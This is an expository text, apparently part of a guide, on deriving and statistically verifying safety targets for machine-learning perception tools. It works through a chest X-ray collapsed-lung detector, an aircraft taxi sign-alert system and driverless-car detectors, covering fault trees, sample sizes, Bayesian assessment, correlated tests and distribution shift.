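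The row about treated patients matters because a tool can learn to detect chest drains, which are used to treat a collapsed lung, instead of the collapsed lung itself. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examined a dataset in which most X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a drain. Performance on patients without drains was far worse than the overall result suggested. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients have drains and are in no danger. An average risk of 2% then means a risk of 4% for untreated patients, and if all 50 permitted misses are untreated patients, two will be seriously harmed instead of one. The hospitals should therefore set the target for untreated patients alone. That allows 25 misses among 500 patients, which is still a sensitivity of 95%, but a tool that relies on detecting drains can't reach it.

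To check this target, the hospitals need test images labelled to show which patients have a drain, and many collections lack those labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a second model to find the drains in one large public dataset, and discarded the images which that model classified with low confidence.

Missed cases can also be less dangerous than average. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a flagging system that ran in the background on 97,651 X-rays from a group of 12 hospitals. It flagged 24 of the 33 unexpected collapsed lungs that had led radiologists to contact the ward, a sensitivity of 73%. Radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain. The risk to such patients may be well below 2%, which would justify a looser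 target. But the study did not measure that risk, and all nine cases had worried radiologists enough to contact the ward.

Developers can usually raise sensitivity by flagging more images, so the hospitals also need a limit on false flags. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulates a tool that moves brain scans with a suspected blocked artery to the front of the queue. The time saved for these patients peaked when the tool falsely flagged about 20% of scans. At that point, patients with bleeding around the brain waited up to about 15 minutes longer on average. With more false flags, the time saved shrank and the delay for patients with bleeding grew to about 50 minutes.

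In the five hospitals, one patient a year with another urgent finding would come to serious harm even without false flags, and with 2,380 false flags a second patient would be harmed. The allowance is two, so the tool may falsely flag at most 2,380 (4.9%) of the 49,000 X-rays without a collapsed lung.

### Dividing a limit with a fault tree

The hospitals added the harms from different failures and multiplied the probabilities along the path from a miss to a harm. Engineers do the same with a fault tree. If any one of several rare events is enough to cause the hazard, their probabilities add, so engineers divide the hazard's limit among them. If two independent events must coincide to cause it, their probabilities multiply, so each can be more frequent.

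Pai applies this to a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. A neural network searches each image from a forward-facing camera for signs, and further software decides whether to raise an alert. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, and the alert is there in case they are distracted. Analysts therefore classed its failure as minor, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

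Pai takes the probability budgets from an earlier study of the system but corrects its fault tree. The earlier analysts treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, but an alert can also be missing when all the equipment is working, because the network missed the sign. Their fault tree allows 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. An aircraft encounters two such signs on an average flight, so they halved the figure, and Pai uses 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

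To turn this into a target for single images, Pai works out how many images the network gets. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the network has to find a sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, in which the system processes twelve images. It confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, in any order, so the alert fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

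If $p$ is the probability of a miss on one image, and the misses are independent, the probability that the alert fails is

$$P(\text{no alert}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

At $p = 0.1$ this comes to 0.00005, a quarter of the budget, and it reaches the full 0.0002 at about $p = 0.124$. Pai sets the target at 0.1, which leaves a margin. A detector that misses one sign image in ten would therefore be good enough for an alert that may fail at most twice in 10,000.

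The result is sensitive to the confirmation rule and the formula. Requiring seven detections would lower the limit to about 0.09, and requiring only five would raise it to about 0.18. The earlier study used a threshold of five and a different formula, the Poisson distribution, which gave a limit of 0.19. By Pai's formula, a detector at that limit would fail about 4 times in 10,000, twice the budget.

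Pai covers only missed signs and acknowledges that this makes the targets too optimistic. With a looser confirmation rule, the system can tolerate more misses but will also raise more false alerts, and crews who hear many false alerts may start to ignore them.

Engineers can also start from the model and work up to the hazard. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) propose calculating an upper bound on a classifier's error rate and using it to derive the probability of a hazard. If the result exceeds the tolerable rate, the developers retrain the classifier with more data. They present this as a vision. The theoretical bounds available for deep networks at the time were orders of magnitude away from the measured error rates.

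### When all the images fail together

Pai's formula holds only if a miss on one image does not make a miss on the next more likely, but twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light from nearly the same angle. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies misses that last a single frame, with the object detected in the frames just before and after, and a six-out-of-twelve rule handles these easily. However, *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes detections at nearby moments as highly correlated and the usual assumption of independence as unrealistic.

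If all twelve images fail together, the confirmation rule doesn't help, and the alert fails with the same probability as a single image, 0.1, which is 500 times the budget. A much weaker correlation also exceeds the budget. Suppose the detector handles ordinary signs as calculated but always misses one sign in 1,000, perhaps because the paint has faded. The miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.1%, but the alert now fails with a probability of at least 0.001, five times the budget.

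Pai concedes that the images are not independent but defends the formula. The targets are derived mathematically from the budget, so they meet it by construction. Random misses also lie between the best case, a perfect detector, and the worst case, one that always fails, so Pai regards targets based on them as the minimum requirement. The formula only sets the targets, and developers have to test the detector on realistic, correlated images to verify that it meets them.

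The argument from construction assumes that misses are independent. If they come in blocks, a detector can meet the target of 0.1 and still exceed the budget 500-fold. A detector can also be safe without meeting the target. One that missed every third image would still get eight out of twelve right each time and would always raise the alert. The distinction between specifying and verifying is more convincing, because Pai also keeps the original requirement of at most 2 failures in 10,000 for the network and the confirmation rule together. Testing complete approaches against that requirement would reveal blocks of misses. The miss rate per image is a useful goal for developers, but meeting it does not show that the alert is reliable enough.

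### Errors that are dangerous only in certain sequences

*The missing link* starts from a dangerous sequence of perception errors rather than a single image. A *hazardous misperception pattern* combines a driving situation with a sequence of errors that would cause a crash in that situation. For example, when a car is waiting to turn left, a series of missed detections might make the road look clear while another car is approaching.

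Each pattern gets a share of the total crash limit $\gamma$:

$$\gamma \ge \gamma_{\text{res}} + \sum_i e_i\, m_i\, c_i.$$

Here $e_i$ is how often the situation arises, $m_i$ the probability that the sequence of errors occurs in it, and $c_i$ the probability that a crash follows. The term $\gamma_{\text{res}}$ covers crashes that fit none of the listed patterns. The paper mentions a possible basis for this term, an American list of situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and leaves 0.6%. However, human drivers caused those crashes, and a learned detector may fail in situations that people handle easily.

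The paper works through one pattern, a stopped car ahead. The detector processes ten frames a second, and a tracker remembers each car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. After that, the automated car may stop braking. The paper uses physics and simulation to show that an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can be enough to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during an approach of up to 55 frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later reused this scenario to test a runtime monitor.

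The researchers measured how often a detector missed the car directly ahead, regardless of its other errors. They treated crowded scenes separately because they expected more misses there.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with a 99% allowance for chance | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |
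| Highest assumed share of approaches | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution per 100,000 approaches | 1.1 | 8.9 |

Crowded scenes contribute most of the calculated risk, although the detector did slightly better in them. Only 67 test frames showed crowded scenes, so the allowance for chance is large, and the formula magnifies it. Raising the miss rate from 6.7% to 11.0% makes the dangerous sequence about 180 times as likely. Collecting more test frames of crowded scenes may therefore lower the calculated risk more than improving the detector would.

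The total is about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. The paper makes two deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that there is a stopped car at every junction and that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash. With junctions 500 metres apart, the detector could then cause a crash every 5,000 kilometres. The paper also makes the optimistic assumption that misses are independent. It acknowledges that this fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it.

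Whether errors can reasonably be treated as independent depends on their cause. The paper suggests that errors caused by rain or snow may be independent from frame to frame, whereas errors caused by a reflective car body persist for as long as that car is in view. Each kind of cause therefore needs its own formula. The cause column of an FMEA worksheet helps the analyst identify which errors are likely to persist across frames, information that an average miss rate does not provide.

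### Scores that improve while the risk rises

Developers often choose between versions of a model by a single overall score. Besides accuracy, a common one is F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct flags, $FP$ of false flags and $FN$ of misses. F1 ignores the many X-rays that the tool correctly leaves unflagged, so a program that never flags anything scores 0 instead of 98%. But like accuracy, it gives a miss and a false flag the same weight.

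Suppose the developers of the X-ray tool change it to flag fewer X-rays. In one hospital, patients with other urgent findings suffered 0.2 serious harms a year before the hospital adopted the tool, and the old version's 476 false flags add another 0.2. The table shows that hospital's 10,000 X-rays before and after the change, assuming that the added harm is proportional to the number of false flags.

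| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed collapsed lungs | 24 | 50 |
| False flags | 476 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Serious harms from misses | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Serious harms among patients with other urgent findings, even without false flags | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Serious harms added by false flags | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Total serious harms a year | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Both scores improve considerably, but total serious harms rise from 0.9 to 1.3 a year. The old version met the limit of one serious harm per 10,000 X-rays, and the new one does not. Weighting the errors by harm would have prevented the mistake. With these figures, a miss causes about 0.02 serious harms on average and a false flag about 0.0004, so a miss does about fifty times as much harm.

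In driving, errors of the same type can also differ in danger. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaches a junction and its detector misses one vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most other objects, but a score designed to reflect danger falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the two vehicles get closer. The researchers picked this scene to make their point, and say that performance and safety agree closely in most scenes. A safety score is therefore most useful in the rare scenes where the two differ, which an average over many scenes hides.

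Several groups have proposed scores of this kind. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe missed detections and measures errors at an object's corners instead of its centre, because a car has to avoid the corners. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) argues that standard scores barely change when a detector places the near side of an obstacle too far away. It checks its own score against collision rates in simulated driving, which is necessary because a score can seem relevant to safety and still predict crashes poorly. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a score that penalises a detector for missing objects the car could hit, but warns that a good score does not guarantee that the whole vehicle is safe.

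A score of 0.58 on such a scale also can't be compared with a limit on crashes per hour. For an assurance case, developers need error rates they can use in the risk calculation, such as the share of approaches on which the alert fails. Burton lists other forms a requirement can take: a maximum number of successive errors, an even spread of errors across different kinds of input, and confidence scores that match the true frequency of errors. The X-ray hospitals would need such confidence scores if they sent uncertain images to a radiographer for a second look.

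Narrowing a measure to the more dangerous cases leaves fewer test cases to estimate it from. CXRDetectAI's maker tested it on 190 collapsed lungs. If half of those patients already had a chest drain, only 95 images would be left for measuring sensitivity in patients without one, where it matters most.

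## How much testing shows that a target is met

The five hospitals want a tool that detects at least 95% of collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, a target they derived from their limit on harm. To check whether a tool meets this target, they run it on X-rays from a sample of such patients and count the collapsed lungs it misses. A poor tool can do well on a few cases by luck, so the sample has to be large enough to make that unlikely.

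### Tests without a miss

Let $p$ be the tool's true miss rate. If the test cases are independent of each other and form a random sample of those the hospitals will see, the tool detects all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tool that misses 5% of collapsed lungs has a 60% chance of detecting ten in a row but only a 4.8% chance of detecting 59. If a tool gets all 59 right, the hospitals can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5%, because a worse tool would pass this test less than one time in 20.

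For any permitted miss rate, the sample must satisfy

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. Halving the permitted miss rate doubles the required number of cases. Raising the confidence level to 99% replaces the 3 with 4.6, so the hospitals would need 90 cases.

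Only X-rays of patients with an untreated collapsed lung count towards the 59. These make up 1% of the X-rays, so the hospitals have to go through about 5,900, or six weeks' work, to find enough.

A tool that meets the target can easily fail this test. One that detects 97% of collapsed lungs has only a one in six chance of getting through 59 cases without a miss, and even one that detects 99% fails almost half the time.

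### Allowing for some misses

The hospitals can tolerate a few misses if they test more cases. With $k$ misses, they need enough cases that a tool right at the limit would rarely do so well:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,0.05^{i}\;0.95^{\,n-i} \le 0.05.$$

| Misses allowed | Cases needed | Time to collect them | Chance that a 99% sensitive tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 6 weeks | 55% |
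| 1 | 93 | 10 weeks | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 3 months | 87% |
| 5 | 208 | 5 months | 98% |

With five misses in 208 cases, the tool's measured sensitivity is 97.6%. It has to be well above 95% because some of it may be luck. CXRDetectAI, the product the FDA cleared in July 2026, found 97.4% of 190 collapsed lungs, missing five. By the same calculation, its makers could claim a sensitivity of at least 94.5% with 95% confidence, just short of the hospitals' target. If only 95 of those patients had no chest drain, the product could have missed at most one of them and still met the target for untreated patients.

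The hospitals have to choose a row of the table before they start. Suppose they plan for 59 cases, see one miss, and then extend the test to 93 cases, hoping for no more misses. A tool that misses 5% of collapsed lungs then has two chances to pass, and will pass 7.5% of the time instead of less than 5%. Each further extension raises that figure.

### A sample for each failure mode

The hospitals' worksheet lists patients lying down as a separate failure mode. About one collapsed lung in five occurs in such a patient, so a sample of 59 would include only about 12 of them. To show 95% sensitivity for this group too, the hospitals need 59 cases from it, which means waiting for about 295 untreated patients, or seven months. They could instead search their archives for patients lying down, but they would then have to weight the combined results by how often each position occurs, because these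 patients would be over-represented in the sample.

With more targets, the tool is also more likely to pass at least one test it should fail. If the hospitals test ten failure modes at 95% confidence, and the tool is just over the limit on all ten, the chance of this is about 40%. To keep it below 5%, they can test each failure mode at 99.5% confidence, which takes 104 cases without a miss instead of 59. A long worksheet therefore requires many more cases, so the hospitals have good reason to reserve separate targets for the failure modes most likely to hurt someone.

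### Hoeffding's bound

Some test results are not simply right or wrong. If a tool outlines the collapsed part of a lung, for example, each image might get a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the outline is correct. The binomial formula above counts failures, so it does not directly fit such scores. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound that does. If $n$ independent results all lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their true average exceeds the measured average by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. For 95% confidence, this gives

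$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{2t^2} \approx \frac{1.5}{t^2}.$$

The bound also works for hits and misses, but it requires many more cases than necessary. If the X-ray tool misses nothing, the margin $t$ between the measured rate and the limit is 0.05, and the hospitals need 600 cases instead of 59. If it misses 2.4%, as with five misses in 208 cases, they need about 2,220.

Hoeffding's formula needs so many cases because it assumes nothing about the results except their range. It therefore has to allow for the largest possible variance, 0.25, which occurs when half the results are 0 and half are 1. The variance at a 5% miss rate is only 0.0475, and the binomial formula needs fewer cases because it accounts for this. The gap widens for rarer failures. If no failures occur in testing, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases by the binomial formula and 1.5 million by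 Hoeffding's.

### Harms too rare to test for

The hospitals could try to test their limit on harm directly, without using the miss rate. To show that at most one patient per 10,000 X-rays comes to serious harm, they would have to follow up the patients from 30,000 X-rays and find no serious harm. A tool that seriously harms 0.9 patients per 10,000 X-rays is within the limit, but it would fail this test 93% of the time.

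Testing the miss rate is much easier, but the safety argument then still depends on the hospitals' unconfirmed estimate that about 4% of untreated patients whose collapsed lung the tool misses will come to serious harm. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 4%, the hospitals would need 74 such patients in a row without serious harm, and a tool that just meets the target misses only 25 a year.

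Aircraft software would take far longer to test. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system with that failure rate runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Engineers testing one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

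Extrapolating from the faults already fixed may not reduce testing to a practical length. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the aircraft target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

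They found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough even for such a strict target. The X-ray tool is closer to this case than a flight computer, because the hospitals can run it on years of stored images in a short time. But someone has to establish the correct answer for every image, which takes much longer than running the tool.

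#### Miles driven without a death

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula for tests without failure, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

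Fleets have since become much larger. By September 2026, the cars of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). This is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their test also requires that nobody is killed over that distance. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The test also assumes that the cars stay the same, but companies keep updating theirs.

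More frequent events can be measured with far less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. Even with only about 64 crashes, the upper 95% bound is about 1.6 per million miles, so chance cannot explain the difference. The comparison is still weak evidence about deaths, because a car could avoid most minor crashes and yet have a rare fault that kills.

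### Starting from partial knowledge

Developers test a driverless car in simulation and check its safety systems before putting it on the road. The formulas so far leave out that work, but Bayesian inference can include it through a *prior*, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. The assessor then uses the test results to update the prior. The resulting confidence is the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, given everything the assessor knows. This differs from the confidence level used so far, which describes how rarely a system over the limit would pass.

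When tests produce few or no failures, confidence that the target is met depends heavily on the prior, and no assessor can justify a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Choosing a convenient prior distribution adds unchecked assumptions. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements would give.

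In their example, the assessor is 90% sure that a car meets its developers' goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. The assessor is also certain that the car's death rate is at least one per million billion miles, since even a perfect driver can have a burst tyre. Of the many priors that fit these beliefs, the least favourable one after driving without a death gives a 90% probability that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% probability that it is slightly more dangerous than human drivers. The 10% goes there because, of all the unacceptable death rates, that one is the most likely to produce a long period without a death.

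Write $\theta$ for the assessor's initial confidence, $\varepsilon$ for the death rate that the developers aim for, and $b$ for the human rate. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

$$c = \frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-b)^n}.$$

An assessor who is 90% sure that the car is safe enough starts with odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to improve the odds by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts out 10% sure needs an improvement by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

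The same formula works for the X-ray tool. Suppose its developers aimed for a miss rate of 2%, and the hospitals want 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%.

| Starting point | Miles without a death | Collapsed lungs without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formula without prior knowledge | 275 million | 59 |
| 90% sure that the goal is met | 69 million | 25 |
| 10% sure that the goal is met | 476 million | 166 |

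The saving comes entirely from the initial confidence. An assessor who was already 95% sure would need no test. The initial 90% confidence therefore needs its own evidence, such as the record of similar systems that passed the same checks, not just the developers' faith in their product. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, one of the method's developers conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on people's prior confidence. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the developers' goal, however far the car drives, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that the car is better than that.

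One death greatly increases the mileage needed. Suppose the company wants to show a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a little over a third of the human rate. With 90% initial confidence, it needs about 186 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.88 billion if there is one. After a death, the least favourable prior puts the 90% on a nearly perfect car, with the lowest death rate the assessor allows. A death is extremely unlikely for such a car, so it is strong evidence for the dangerous alternative. If the assessor had set the lowest possible rate a thousand times higher, 2.2 billion miles would be enough. Before the death, that limit made no difference, and few people would have argued about it.

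### Tests that resemble each other

All these calculations assume that one test result does not affect the chances of the next. Fifty-nine X-rays from 20 patients do not meet this condition, because a tool that recognises a collapsed lung in one image will probably recognise it in another image of the same patient. The hospitals should use one image per patient and spread the cases over different machines and departments. Some dependence may remain, for example if a machine has a fault that affects every image for a week.

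In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) calculated how much a small doubt about whether tests are independent can weaken a reliability claim. In their model, one failure can make the next test more likely to fail. They consider a system that passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the system's failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor instead thinks there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the 99% bound rises to one in ten, more than 2,000 times as high.

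A long run of successes may mean that the system is reliable, or that all the tests fell within one easy stretch. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 independent tests has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 in a row. An unreliable system whose tests all succeed or all fail together, with a 10% chance of failing, has a 90% chance of passing them all. A longer run is less likely from the first system but no less likely from the second, so the assessor's confidence eventually falls with each further success.

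A few failures can help here. If the results were perfectly correlated, the system would have failed every test or none, so a mixture of successes and failures rules that out. The assessor's confidence can then approach certainty, though only after many more tests. Confidence also doesn't collapse if the system may be completely free of faults, as a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor might be, but nobody can reasonably assume that of a learned model.

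These are worst cases, and an assessor will usually know enough to exclude some of them. They still give the hospitals a reason to vary the test conditions deliberately and to record them. If the tool does equally well on different machines and in different months, it is less plausible that its good results came from a single easy stretch of testing.

### Recording what kind of failure occurred

Test records often contain only the number of errors, which is not enough to show that a target for misses is met. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that missing details can mislead an assessor even when the claim concerns only the total number of errors.

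Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor in a driverless car that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm, by stopping a safe manoeuvre, or miss a dangerous one. Before the test, the assessor is 90% sure that the monitor makes at most about one error in nine billion decisions. The assessor also accepts that neither kind of error can be rarer than one in a million billion. The monitor makes enough correct decisions in a row to give the assessor 95% confidence that its total error rate is within some limit, then makes one error. Salako and Muhammad ask how many more correct decisions would restore 95% confidence in that limit.

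Suppose the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before the error. If the log records only that an error occurred, about ten billion more correct decisions are enough to restore the assessor's confidence, an increase of roughly 1%. If it records which kind of error occurred, the assessor needs about ten trillion more, over ten times the original run. And if the assessor has set a lower limit only for the total error rate, and not for the rate of each kind of error, no number of correct decisions will restore that confidence.

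These results come from the least favourable prior. Suppose the error was a miss. The assessor's knowledge is consistent with a good monitor whose errors are almost all false alarms. Such a monitor would almost never miss anything, so a miss is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the log doesn't show whether the error was a miss or a false alarm, the assessor cannot use this reasoning and may attribute the error to chance. The conclusion can then be far too optimistic, even though the calculation looks cautious because it uses the least favourable prior for an unspecified error.

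This gives developers an incentive to record less, because they can then regain their claimed confidence sooner. Salako and Muhammad propose a conservative calculation for records that already lack the detail. With two unidentified errors, for example, the assessor calculates the confidence for two misses, for two false alarms and for one of each, and uses the lowest result. A company that wants a higher result then has to find out which errors occurred.

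The monitor's errors can be hard to identify. When it lets a manoeuvre go ahead, later events usually show whether the manoeuvre was dangerous. But when it makes the car brake and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To judge which, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, using a model of how other drivers would have behaved. Salako and Muhammad do not include this uncertainty in their calculations, and they chose their error rates to illustrate the method, without linking them to crashes.

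For the X-ray tool, a useful record would include the software version, the image, the machine, the patient's position, whether there was a chest drain, and whether the error was a miss or a false flag. Most of these items come from the failure-mode worksheet. If the hospitals do not record the patient's position during the test, they cannot later check whether patients lying down account for most of the misses.

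### Certifying a system against a public limit

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to turn such statistics into official certificates. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or sensor noise. A statistical tool then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate within that range. The system gets its certificate only if the bound is below the limit.

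Separating the two steps has several advantages. The authority makes the value judgement openly, before anyone has measured the system. Outsiders can repeat the measurement without access to the model's internals, and after an update they can test the new version against the same limit.

The measurement relies on two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes many copies of one image and adds a small random disturbance to each. For each copy, it records the highest score the model gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be transformed to fit one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a disturbance would cause an error. gRoMA repeats this for many images of the same kind, averages the results and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's bound.

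#### Measuring one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with a camera system that brakes for pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and, following FMEA, divide it among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, weighted by how often each occurs. This is a sensible use of failure modes, because if the system fails the test, engineers can see which failure mode to work on. But the example contains no measurements from a real braking system, and the method probably could not produce them for such a low failure rate.

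Under Hoeffding's bound, a developer would need at least 2.3 billion billion images to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a billion. Processing them would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. Levy and Perl note that the developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but do not give the figure for this limit. A sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality reduces the number to about 4.6 billion, which is still far more pedestrian images than anyone could collect and check.

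The bell curve is another weak point. A probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, where a sample of a few thousand disturbed images contains no data. The scores can fit the curve well in the middle but poorly at the edge. Levy and Perl report good agreement with exact calculations. In one experiment with random typing errors in text, RoMA estimated a success rate of 94.44%, and the true figure was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a probability of one in a billion.

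The limit is also per hour, whereas the tools calculate a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If each wrong image could cause a failure, and the errors were independent, the limit per image would have to be 36,000 times smaller than the hourly limit. If the system brakes only after several detections in a row, the conversion depends on how errors cluster, which neither tool measures.

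For a limit such as 5%, these numerical problems largely disappear. It is then reasonable to ask whether the tools measure the right thing.

#### Robustness and failure in use

gRoMA examines only images that the model classifies correctly before the disturbance. It therefore measures how easily a correct answer changes, and leaves out the cases that the model gets wrong from the start. The invented X-ray tool misses 12% of collapsed lungs on ordinary images. Suppose that slight noise turns only one in 1,000 of its correct answers into a miss. A certificate based on gRoMA would give a failure rate of about 0.1%, although the hospitals would see about 12%.

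If $e$ is the miss rate on undisturbed images and $r$ is the chance that a disturbance spoils a correct answer, the miss rate in use is at most

$$e + (1-e)\,r.$$

gRoMA estimates only $r$. To find $e$, the hospitals need the ordinary test on collapsed lungs described earlier, and for this tool $e$ accounts for nearly all the risk. A tool that recognises chest drains instead of collapsed lungs could also get an excellent certificate, because a little noise does not hide a drain. Levy and Perl warn that a badly chosen range of disturbances could lead to a certificate that does not reflect real safety. Here the range could be perfectly realistic and the certificate would still leave out most of the misses.

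Robustness tests are more useful for particular rows of the worksheet. If the hospitals worry that an ageing X-ray machine produces grainier images, they can add realistic grain to images the tool now reads correctly and count how many collapsed lungs the tool then misses. They would learn how much the ageing machine adds to the 12%, and could decide when to replace it.

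## When real use differs from the test data

Suppose a car's stop-sign detector misses 1% of stop signs by day and 8% at night. If 10% of the test images are night scenes, the test gives a miss rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. A delivery company then buys the cars and drives them mainly in the evening and early morning, so 40% of the stop signs they pass are in the dark. The miss rate is now 3.8%. As with the X-ray tool at the second hospital, only the mix of cases has changed. A bigger test with the same 10% of night scenes would still give about 1.7%, only with a smaller margin of error.

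Language models have the same problem. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Someone who asked both kinds of question equally often would get a correct answer about 73% of the time, but someone who asked only the second kind would get one about 55% of the time. The evaluation used made-up mixes of questions because nobody had measured what real users ask.

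### Weighting results by situation

Developers who know the mix of situations in use can correct for it. If $m_k$ is the miss rate in situation $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of stop signs that the cars meet in that situation, the miss rate in use is

$$m = \sum_k w_k\, m_k.$$

For the delivery company this gives 3.8% without any new images. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates the method with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy there is 90.7%, and both testers would get this figure by reweighting their results to match that ratio.

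Reweighting works only if the miss rate within each situation is the same in the test as in use. If the night images come from lit city streets and the company drives on unlit country roads, the 8% is wrong and reweighting can't correct it. Wiesbrock recommends dividing situations further until failures are equally likely throughout each one, but concedes that developers can hardly do this systematically. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most methods for estimating performance without fresh labels make a similar assumption, that some inputs become more common but the link between an input and its correct answer stays the same. The paper covers cases where the population changes and data quality declines at the same time. The delivery company would face this if it drove more at night and let its cameras get dirty.

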